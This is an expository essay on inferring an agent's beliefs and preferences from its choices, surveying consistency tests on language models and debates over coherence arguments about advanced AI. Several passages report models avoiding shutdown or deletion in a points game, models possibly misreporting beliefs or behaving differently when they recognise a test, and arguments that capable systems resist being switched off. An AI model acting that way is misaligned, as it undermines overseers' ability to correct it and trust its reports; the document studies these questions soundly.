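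Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much worse the mistaken option is for the agent. This works only if the observer knows how noisy the agent is and what form the noise takes. The last row corresponds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in which utility has an arbitrary zero and unit. Here the gambles determine the value of each complete course of events, up to the choice of zero and unit, but not how that value is divided among the steps.

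The ambiguity is often harmless. Someone building a robot courier for the same town can use either reward function, because both produce the same deliveries. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to choose the best actions in the environment where the observer collected them.

These differences can matter in a new environment. Suppose that in another town the shortcut always leads to the back door. A courier with rewards of 10 at each door still likes the shortcut, but one with rewards of 20 at the front door and 0 at the back gets nothing from it. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the chances of an action's results change. If rewards may depend on where an action leads, data of the kinds in the first two rows do not limit what the average reward of such an action could be in the new environment.

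Observing the agent in several environments therefore helps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Rewards learned in the first world also work in the second, but not vice versa, because the second layout never forces the agent to make some of the revealing choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that learned rewards will transfer if the environments are varied enough, even when the observer still can't determine the rewards completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from a single environment removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

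In principle, an observer could identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone by designing environments to test the agent. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this requires an agent that chooses optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to every new environment, and an observer who can see everything relevant. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Even testing in many environments would not distinguish the anti-rational agent from the rational one, because the two behave the same way in all of them.

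### Do the fitted numbers describe the agent?

Even if an observer makes all these assumptions and finds credences and utilities that fit the agent's choices, whether they are the agent's own depends partly on what a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*) regards preferences as mental states that, together with beliefs, cause choices. Others regard them as patterns in the choices themselves.

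Hausman's main example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and poisons himself. Juliet has taken a potion and will soon wake up, so Romeo could elope with her, but he doesn't know this. If preferring an option just meant choosing it from those available, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet.

A defender of revealed preference could accept this and say that economists use "preference" as a technical term. Hausman replies that economists need the ordinary meaning for their own explanations. When Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, shares in private prisons rose because his opponent had proposed closing them. To explain the rise, an economist has to mention investors' beliefs about future profits and their preference for higher returns, which nobody was offered as an option. Game theory also requires preferences between things the player can't choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*,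 Darcy's decision to propose depends on how much he wants Elizabeth to accept, which is up to her.

Hausman objects that defining a preference as what someone would choose if they could gives up the original attraction of revealed preference, which was that anyone can observe a choice. Nobody can observe what King Charles would do if he could decide whether the United States stays in NATO. To predict it, we would also need to know what he believed about the consequences.

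In 2021 the philosopher Johanna Thoma defended revealed preference while accepting that an economist has to know how the agent sees the options, which requires some knowledge of its beliefs. Romeo believes Juliet is dead, so he sees his options as dying or living without her, and his choice reveals a preference between those two. Thoma argues that if the options are described as the agent sees them, a preference can still be a pattern of choice. Her defence handles Romeo's case well, but it depends entirely on the first assumption, that the observer has described the options correctly.

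Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued for the opposite view in 2016, that preferences are distinct from choices even if choices are our main evidence about them. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories need them, although all the evidence comes from instruments. On this view, two theories can predict the same choices but give conflicting accounts of the agent, and at most one of them is right.

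Dietrich and List's position makes it meaningful to ask whether the fitted numbers are correct, but it also makes the question harder to answer. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy the usual axioms can be described using degrees of belief that don't obey the laws of probability. Zynda's alternative measures belief on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1. The man with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day then believes in rain to degree 6.4 and in a dry day to degree 4.6. These add up to 11, although his belief that one or the other will happen has degree 10.

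To keep his choices the same, we only have to change the rule by which he makes them. He now multiplies the utility of each outcome by his degree of belief minus 1, instead of by his credence. Every option's value is then nine times its expected utility, so he ranks the options as before. The axioms therefore can't show that an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability unless we already know that the agent maximises expected utility.

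If Zynda has only changed the units, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, then both scales describe the same beliefs, and there is no fact about the man for the observer to miss. But then it is also a matter of convention that his beliefs add up in the way that probability requires, so a representation theorem can't be a reason to think that beliefs ought to do so.

Meacham and Weisberg, who devised the case of Sherlock Holmes and the blow to the head, argue more broadly that representation theorems can neither define credences and utilities nor justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility.

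Economists often avoid the dispute about what preferences are by saying that people choose "as if" they had the fitted credences and utilities. Dekel and Lipman do this too. They hold that a model can be useful even if the story behind it isn't literally true, but that a believable story is still a reason to trust the model's predictions in new situations. A man on a diet might most like to commit himself to a healthy dish, least like to commit himself to a fattening one, and rank leaving the choice open between the two. He could have this ranking because he expects to resist the fattening dish with an unpleasant effort, as in a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, or because he expects that he may give in, as in Dekel and Lipman's own model.

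Both models fit his preferences about committing himself, so we can't tell from those preferences whether he expects a struggle or a lapse. We can distinguish the models once we also see what he eats when he has left the choice open. Dekel and Lipman would also accept evidence other than choices. If a model implies that people decide by looking at a certain piece of information, and eye tracking shows that they never look at it, Dekel and Lipman would doubt the model even if it had predicted every choice so far.

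## Consistency tests on language models

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide a series of budgets between two goods. Its average CCEI, which measures how closely choices satisfy GARP, was above 0.997, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults who divided points between two accounts. But an agent can get a perfect score with a simple rule, such as always spending half its budget on each good.

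Later researchers asked about a much wider range of options and tested other axioms. Language models suit this kind of research because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so no answer influences the next.

### Fitting one utility function to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a kayak", a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. In each prompt, the researchers labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only with the letter. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to balance out any tendency to pick A.

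A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. A program therefore chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons so far and seemed close in utility. The researchers then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

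Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons, and did so more accurately for larger and more capable models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. Settling every pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the possible results, even when a model had to judge the probabilities itself. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems, which become more consistent as the models get larger.

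Mazeika and colleagues also looked for these utilities inside the models by training linear probes, simple formulas that predict something from a model's activations. The probes estimated the utility of an outcome while the model read its description. In the largest models, they predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did. So the activations contain something like a ranking of outcomes, but a probe can't show that the model uses this information to choose. Testing that would require altering the information and seeing whether the choices changed. The probes may also be picking up how good people generally consider an outcome, which a model could learn from its training text. Larger models had utilities more similar to each other, and the researchers suspect this is because their training data overlaps.

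In a separate test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The fitted utilities are therefore related to the models' open answers, but they fail to predict many of them.

### Making one option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this because they doubted that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes was good evidence of consistent values. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and arranged variations of each one on a ladder of seven steps, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. In a ladder about a new freedom, for example, the freedom might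 come with many conditions on the lowest step and none on the highest.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, and human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then acted as a judge, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders whose order it reliably recovered. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. This gave seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, for each combination of ladder and fixed statement. The monotonicity score is the share of these 3,000 combinations in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

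p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The table gives the scores of six models with and without reasoning, which means working through a problem in text before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

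The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5 percent. When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the higher one 99 percent of the time even without reasoning, so the models' failures did not come from misjudging which steps were better. Yet GPT-5.4 often chose a statement over a fixed alternative and then chose the alternative over an improved version of the statement. Together with its preference for the improved version over the original, these choices form a cycle.

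Reasoning raised the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. It helped least on the subjects where models were least consistent without it. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 7 to 10 percent on religion, but from 56 to 90 percent on statements about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training texts contain more disagreement about religion than about saving lives, and that models reproduce it.

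Model size had no steady effect on scores. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which does not use reasoning, scored 60.0 percent, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that this makes the small models more consistent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may score differently.

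These results conflict with the claim that consistency grows with scale, but they are compatible with a low rate of cycles. Randomly chosen outcomes are often far apart, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. The score is also strict, since a single dip is enough to fail. If each of the six steps up the ladder had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, only 0.92⁶, or about 61 percent, of the combinations would pass. An average near 60 percent could therefore come from models that respect the order at more than nine steps in ten. In line with this, for about 95 percent of the ladders, knowing the step helped predict held-out choices.

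### Trading points against shutdown

A language model has no use for a kayak, so its answers about kayaks may not show much about what it wants. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) chose outcomes that would affect the model itself. In their game, the model's goal is to maximise its points, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, which the prompt ranks in severity from 0 (none) to 10. Five versions of the game each had a different penalty: shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities or more human oversight. A sixth version had no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. Eight models played each version 50 times at every rank, which gave 48 combinations of model and outcome.

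The rank had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 of the 48 combinations. The researchers counted a combination as meaningfully consistent only if the effect was also fairly large and always went in the same direction as the rank rose, and only five qualified. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the extra points gradually as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion up to rank 4 and avoided it from rank 5, while Claude Opus 4.1 avoided it at every rank above 0.

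Models may avoid deletion only to earn points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told the models they were playing the final round. The pattern of changes in their behavior did not fit a strategy aimed only at collecting points.

The low count of five out of 48 does not show widespread inconsistency, because most of the other combinations need not involve any. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 of them. A model that takes three points whatever the penalty satisfies every axiom and follows the prompt's instructions. The 17 combinations with a weak trade-off are better evidence of conflict, because in most of them the choices moved back and forth as the rank rose.

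Even some of those reversals may be noise. Suppose a model takes the three points with probability 0.95 at each of two neighbouring ranks. With 50 trials at each rank, there is about a 40 percent chance that it will take them more often at the higher rank. One such reversal could disqualify a model that had a stable trade-off and only made occasional errors.

### Which axioms models satisfy

Other researchers have tested the axioms one at a time. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with a single letter and did not reason first. The table shows the range of the models' scores, where 1 is perfect.

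| Axiom | What the model had to do | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio improves from worse than a fixed one to better | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
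| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios after a clearly worse one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Reflexivity | Pick each letter equally often when the portfolios are identical | 0.000 | 0.836 |

Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, but nine of the 12 scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means that they nearly always picked the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the same habit could determine the choice between two that are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented most pairs in both orders and subtracted the effect of position before they scored the other axioms, including transitivity.

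The test of irrelevant alternatives is stricter than the one Nielsen and Rehbeck gave to people. In their test, only a different choice counts as a violation, but here a change in the odds is enough, even if the favourite stays the same. A score of 0.3 on one comparison means that the extra portfolio changed the odds between the original two by a factor of about 5.7, for example from an even split to 17 to 3. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable, while the strength of its preferences depends on which other options are available.

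In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models satisfy the four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. However, the prompts for the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model given that goal can use arithmetic to choose a 67 percent chance of $30 over a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. These two tests therefore measure how well a model carries out an assigned goal, and don't show whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

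The transitivity test left some preferences open. For example, one set of questions compared telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent so that someone dies, and telling a truth that gets someone killed. To test completeness, Tak and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a violation if the model's choice changed. A model that always answers A would fail completeness in their test, but in Buchanan and Foster's it would pass completeness and fail reflexivity, so scores for the same axiom can't simply be compared across studies.

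Models do worse on transitivity when every option is a moral wrong. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two violations was worse, for example damaging an ally's equipment or destroying a religious site. The violations covered seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and sanctity. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted the weak utility model, which allows only one ranking. Another 8 fitted the stricter high certainty model, and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

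These figures are much better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and an agent that settled each pair by coin toss would produce a ranking without cycles only about once in 400 sets. But the rankings depended heavily on the order of presentation. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. At one level of severity, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

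Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between these results and the near-perfect transitivity of the investment choices. Buchanan and Foster scored each trio of portfolios separately, after correcting for position. By contrast, a set of seven principles contains 35 trios, and the whole set fails if any one of them contains a cycle. Wasson and colleagues also kept the two presentation orders separate. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test, although none of Gemini's individual sets had passed the mixture test. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles.

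All five models answered the moral questions without reasoning. Given what Ajayi and Tak and their colleagues found, the models might have been more consistent if they had used reasoning.

### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

Tests of beliefs are easier to run on language models than on most people, because a model will readily state a probability for anything. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out conditions that a forecaster's probabilities F should satisfy. Among them are

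- F(P) + F(not P) = 1
- F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q say the same thing in different words
- F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q
- F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q).

Suppose a model gives a recession a probability of 0.5, an interest rate cut 0.4, both together 0.2, and at least one of them 0.6. These probabilities are inconsistent because the first two should have the same sum as the last two, but 0.5 + 0.4 is 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.6 is 0.8.

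A model could pass all these checks and still ignore its stated probabilities when it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in medical diagnosis. They described a patient and asked a model for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used four medical problems and tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either a lot of reasoning or very little.

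If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about a patient's condition, the model's decision should add no information. For example, a model might give a hundred patients a 30 percent probability of being ill but diagnose only half of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest, the model must have used information in its decisions that it left out of the stated probability. All 16 combinations of set-up and medical problem failed this test. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning.

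The second requirement is that, as a model's stated probability of illness rises, it should move towards actions that suit ill patients. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly did this. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, and the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout with fever patients, violated even that. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both requirements exactly when its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent that actually holds the stated beliefs. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's utilities. A sufficiently capable model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still meet both requirements.

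The stated probabilities also conflicted with one another. A model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would state after learning another fact, such as the patient's age group, weighted by how likely each possible value of that fact is. All the language models typically deviated from this rule by more than a statistical model trained on the real data did, and none was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

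*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a closer match between models' stated beliefs and their decisions when the models predicted their own success. The models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated, and were consistent with utility functions that increased with profit.

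A single stated probability may be a poor measure of a belief that shows up more clearly across many answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment had produced the higher result. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's answers about one case all depend on a single number z, its belief. For a yes-or-no question j,

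log odds of "yes" = aⱼ + bⱼ × (log odds of z),

where aⱼ and bⱼ stay the same for every case. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Less capable models did much worse. Allowing each case a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

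Because aⱼ and bⱼ can differ between questions, this method allows some plain contradictions. A model could say an event has a 60 percent chance and still pass if it predictably refused a bet on it at 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test with three descriptions of the same decision. An instruction to act above a probability of one third, a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2 to 1 should all lead to the same choices. Using data from two of the descriptions, they predicted the most capable models' choices under the third with high accuracy.

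### Comparing stated preferences with choices

Nobody actually gives a model a kayak after it picks one, and Mazeika and colleagues call most of what they measured stated preferences. Even so, a utility function fitted to many such answers can conflict with what the model says when someone asks it directly. To compare goods, they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of N units of each good. The curves for GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

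An extreme ratio can come from a small difference in utility. On these curves, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life if b is higher for Japan than for the United States by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. If utility rises steeply with the number of lives, with a = 1, the gap in b must be 2.3, which is large on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. If utility barely rises with the number, with a = 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. An extreme ratio may therefore reflect the model's low sensitivity to the number of lives as well as its ranking of the two countries.

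*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a model's utilities from its decisions under uncertainty and the probabilities it states. Suppose a model recommends treatment only when it puts the chance of disease above 20 percent. At that threshold, 0.2 times the harm of a missed case equals 0.8 times the harm of needless treatment, so the model is counting a missed case as four times as bad as needless treatment. If a doctor had told it to count a missed case as nine times as bad, it should have started recommending treatment at 10 percent.

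*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yamin and colleagues recovered preferences this way and found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of faithfully adopting the ones a user specifies. The inference depends on the stated probabilities, which their diagnosis study found to be incomplete. If the model said the chance of disease was 20 percent but believed it was 40, it would be treating a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Wasson and colleagues cite another study in which the values models reported did not predict their later judgements.

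### Order, wording, roles, refusals and sampling

Averaging over both orders of presentation can hide a model's habit of picking one position. If a model always answers A, every option wins half of its comparisons, and Mazeika and colleagues' method would treat the model as indifferent between all 500 outcomes. On Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, the model's win rate would be 0.5 at every step. Because the rate never falls, the model would get a perfect monotonicity score, although direct comparisons between the steps would reveal the habit.

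The same habit can also make a model look less consistent than it is. If it picks the ladder statement in both orders at the fourth step, but in only one order at the fifth, its win rate falls from 1 to 0.5 and the ladder fails. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report results for each order separately.

Wording made little difference to the overall utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions among software engineering records, and each model's utilities remained strongly correlated across these versions. But with such a varied list of options, the correlation can be high even if many options with similar utilities switch order. Yamin and colleagues found that asking for a probability under a rule that rewards accuracy changed the answers of GPT-5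 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed substantially more.

An assigned role can change a model's preferences without making them much less consistent. When Tak and colleagues told the small model Qwen3-4B to answer as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure payment, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. A researcher who saw only the frightened answers could fit a very cautious utility function to them, but the model is less cautious without the role.

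Studies also differ in how they treat models that don't choose. Ajayi and colleagues dropped answers they couldn't interpret when they compared steps of the same ladder, while Tak and colleagues counted "undecidable" as a violation of completeness. Yamin and colleagues let models defer and treated deferring as a choice with its own penalty. When a prompt requires a letter, the model has no good way to indicate a lack of preference. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, a Qwen3 model had to choose between $20 and $30. Its reasoning included the claims that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the letter for $30.

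Sampling affects how decisive a model appears. A model computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. If A's score exceeds B's by d and only these two answers are possible, it picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where τ is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. With d = 0.2, the model picks A 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks A every time. The preference is the same in each case, so a model's apparent certainty depends partly on a setting that the researcher chose. The average utilities are less sensitive. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between those they fitted at different temperatures.

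## From consistent choices to the goals of an artificial system

Suppose a language model passes a demanding set of consistency tests, and the utility function that best fits its answers ranks company profit above customers' safety. A company that wants the model to run part of its business needs to know whether the model would really pursue profit at customers' expense. To infer that goal from the fitted function, the company has to accept four premises:

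1. The choices belong to one agent, and not to several roles that the model plays.
2. The function predicts what the model will choose in new situations.
3. Something inside the model that corresponds to the function helps cause its behaviour.
4. The model behaves in use much as it does in the tests.

A model could pass every test even if all four premises were false. If the company gave each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones were true, it could be only about 41 percent confident in all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

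### Evidence for the four premises

A model can answer as a cautious banker in one conversation and as a gambler in the next. If it is consistent within each role, a different utility function can fit its choices in each, and neither function has to be the model's own. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. That makes the test fairer, but passing it then shows only that the model's choices in that role are consistent. To find out whether there is one agent behind the roles, a researcher can ask the same questions in many roles, and with no role assigned, and check whether a single utility function fits all the answers. If the banker and the gambler disagree about risk but both refuse to sell a dangerous product, the refusal is a better candidate for the model's own preference than either attitude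 to risk.

Predicting new choices is a harder test of a utility function than fitting past ones. Three utility functions fitted Carla's purchases of fruit but gave different predictions of what she would buy next. Researchers often hold back some of a model's answers and predict them from the rest, but if all the questions come from the same list, this reveals little about other situations. A better test would be to fit the function to one kind of choice, such as comparisons between two outcomes, and use it to predict another kind, such as which supplier the model recommends. Ajayi and colleagues connect this with trust, since it is hard to rely on someone whose choice in one situation is no guide to their choice in a similar one, however sensible each choice looks by itself.

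The causal premise separates having a goal from behaving as if one had it. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom as if it wanted to be as low as possible, but one couldn't adjust anything in the marble to make it want something else. Turning a thermostat's dial, however, changes the temperature at which the room settles. Mazeika and colleagues used probes to find patterns in models' activations that track utility. To show that such a pattern works like a dial, researchers would have to alter it and find that the model's choices about profit shift as the function predicts while its other choices stay the same.

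The last premise needs evidence from real work. In most tests a model picks a lettered answer and its choice has no consequences, whereas in use it may spend hours on a task and move real money. A model that recognizes a test may also choose differently. A company could compare the model's test answers with records of what it did on similar jobs.

### Must capable systems become consistent?

Some researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable system will have to be consistent, whatever the results of today's tests. Steve Omohundro made the case in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, later developed it. They argue that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it, as the woman did when she paid a penny to get back her own cup of tea. Advanced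 systems, on this view, will not make such mistakes, so they will act as if they maximised expected utility. Proponents usually add that such a system is likely to seek resources and resist being switched off.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the conclusion has very little content. His reasoning, set out in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. This extends Maurice's defence of his travel plans to all behaviour, so even the woman with the tea maximises utility if she values going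 round in a circle.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but holds that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes one such connection. The axioms alone may permit any behaviour, but they restrict an agent that already has certain preferences and beliefs. If a system cares about money and believes each round of swaps costs a penny, it has a reason to stop swapping. Grace concludes that there is pressure towards consistency but no guarantee of it.

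Training can add to the pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. When developers reward a system only for what it has achieved by the end of a task, they select against habits that waste time and money, including a preference for going round in circles. That seems a good reason to expect some goal-directed systems, but it depends on what developers reward and does not follow from the axioms alone.

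The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument at an earlier point. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviews the theorems that the argument's proponents cite and finds none that links failing to maximise expected utility with choosing a worse strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with four axioms and does not concern losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, showing that a policy for acting on observations maximises expected utility exactly when no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

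Money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's link violations of the axioms to losses, but they need further assumptions to do so. Thornley concentrates on completeness. If the woman who can't rank a job in Oslo against one in Lisbon holds the Oslo offer, she might swap it for the Lisbon offer, since she doesn't prefer Oslo. She might then swap Lisbon for the same Oslo job at $1,000 less a year, because such a small pay cut doesn't make her prefer Lisbon. She would end up with a worse version of her original offer.

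But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can protect herself by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up Oslo at full pay for Lisbon, she refuses to swap Lisbon for Oslo at lower pay. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent is safe from every money pump for completeness, yet no utility function represents its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against this agent either.

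Under this policy, whether the woman accepts the lower-paid Oslo job depends on what she has already turned down, so a tester who ignores that history could mistake her sensible choices for inconsistent ones.

In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, a reader objects that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other arguments for the same conclusion. This partly misplaces the burden of proof, because proponents of coherence arguments are the ones claiming that advanced systems must be consistent. But Thornley's policy shows only that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, and developers might produce agents with complete preferences for other reasons.

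Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour. He instead finds a gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Under a mild further assumption, it will pay some fixed price, perhaps a penny, to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 percent or one in a million. The agent removes a risk each time it pays, so it has no guaranteed loss, although its behaviour looks odd.

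Bales also doubts that avoiding exploitation is worth the effort. A flaw that nobody exploits does no harm, and anyone determined to take advantage of a system can use lies or threats, which also work on perfectly consistent agents. Developers who work on making a system consistent have less time to improve, say, its understanding of financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Companies can survive strong competition even though their boards decide by vote, which can produce inconsistent preferences. On a board of three, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X.

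Bales still expects that developers' efforts to make systems competent will tend to push them closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. If so, systems should be more consistent in everyday choices than in strange ones, and passing a test of everyday choices would be poor evidence of consistency in strange ones. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also rejects the claim that we could predict what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility. This problem would remain even if systems became consistent, because a system might satisfy every axiom and still have almost any goal.

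### Searching for beliefs inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) also used consistency to look for what a language model takes to be true in its activations, without relying on what it says or on labeled answers. They reasoned that "yes" and "no" can't both be the true answer to a clear question, so the probabilities of the two answers must add up to 1, and that few features of a model's activations besides truth would have this property.

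Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by turning each question into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", one statement gives the answer "yes" and the other gives "no". The researchers record the model's activations for both, and remove the general difference between "yes" statements and "no" statements, which reflects only the wording. They then train a probe to turn the activations for a statement into a probability. If x⁺ is the "yes" statement and x⁻ the "no" statement, the probe's penalty for the question is

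[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]².

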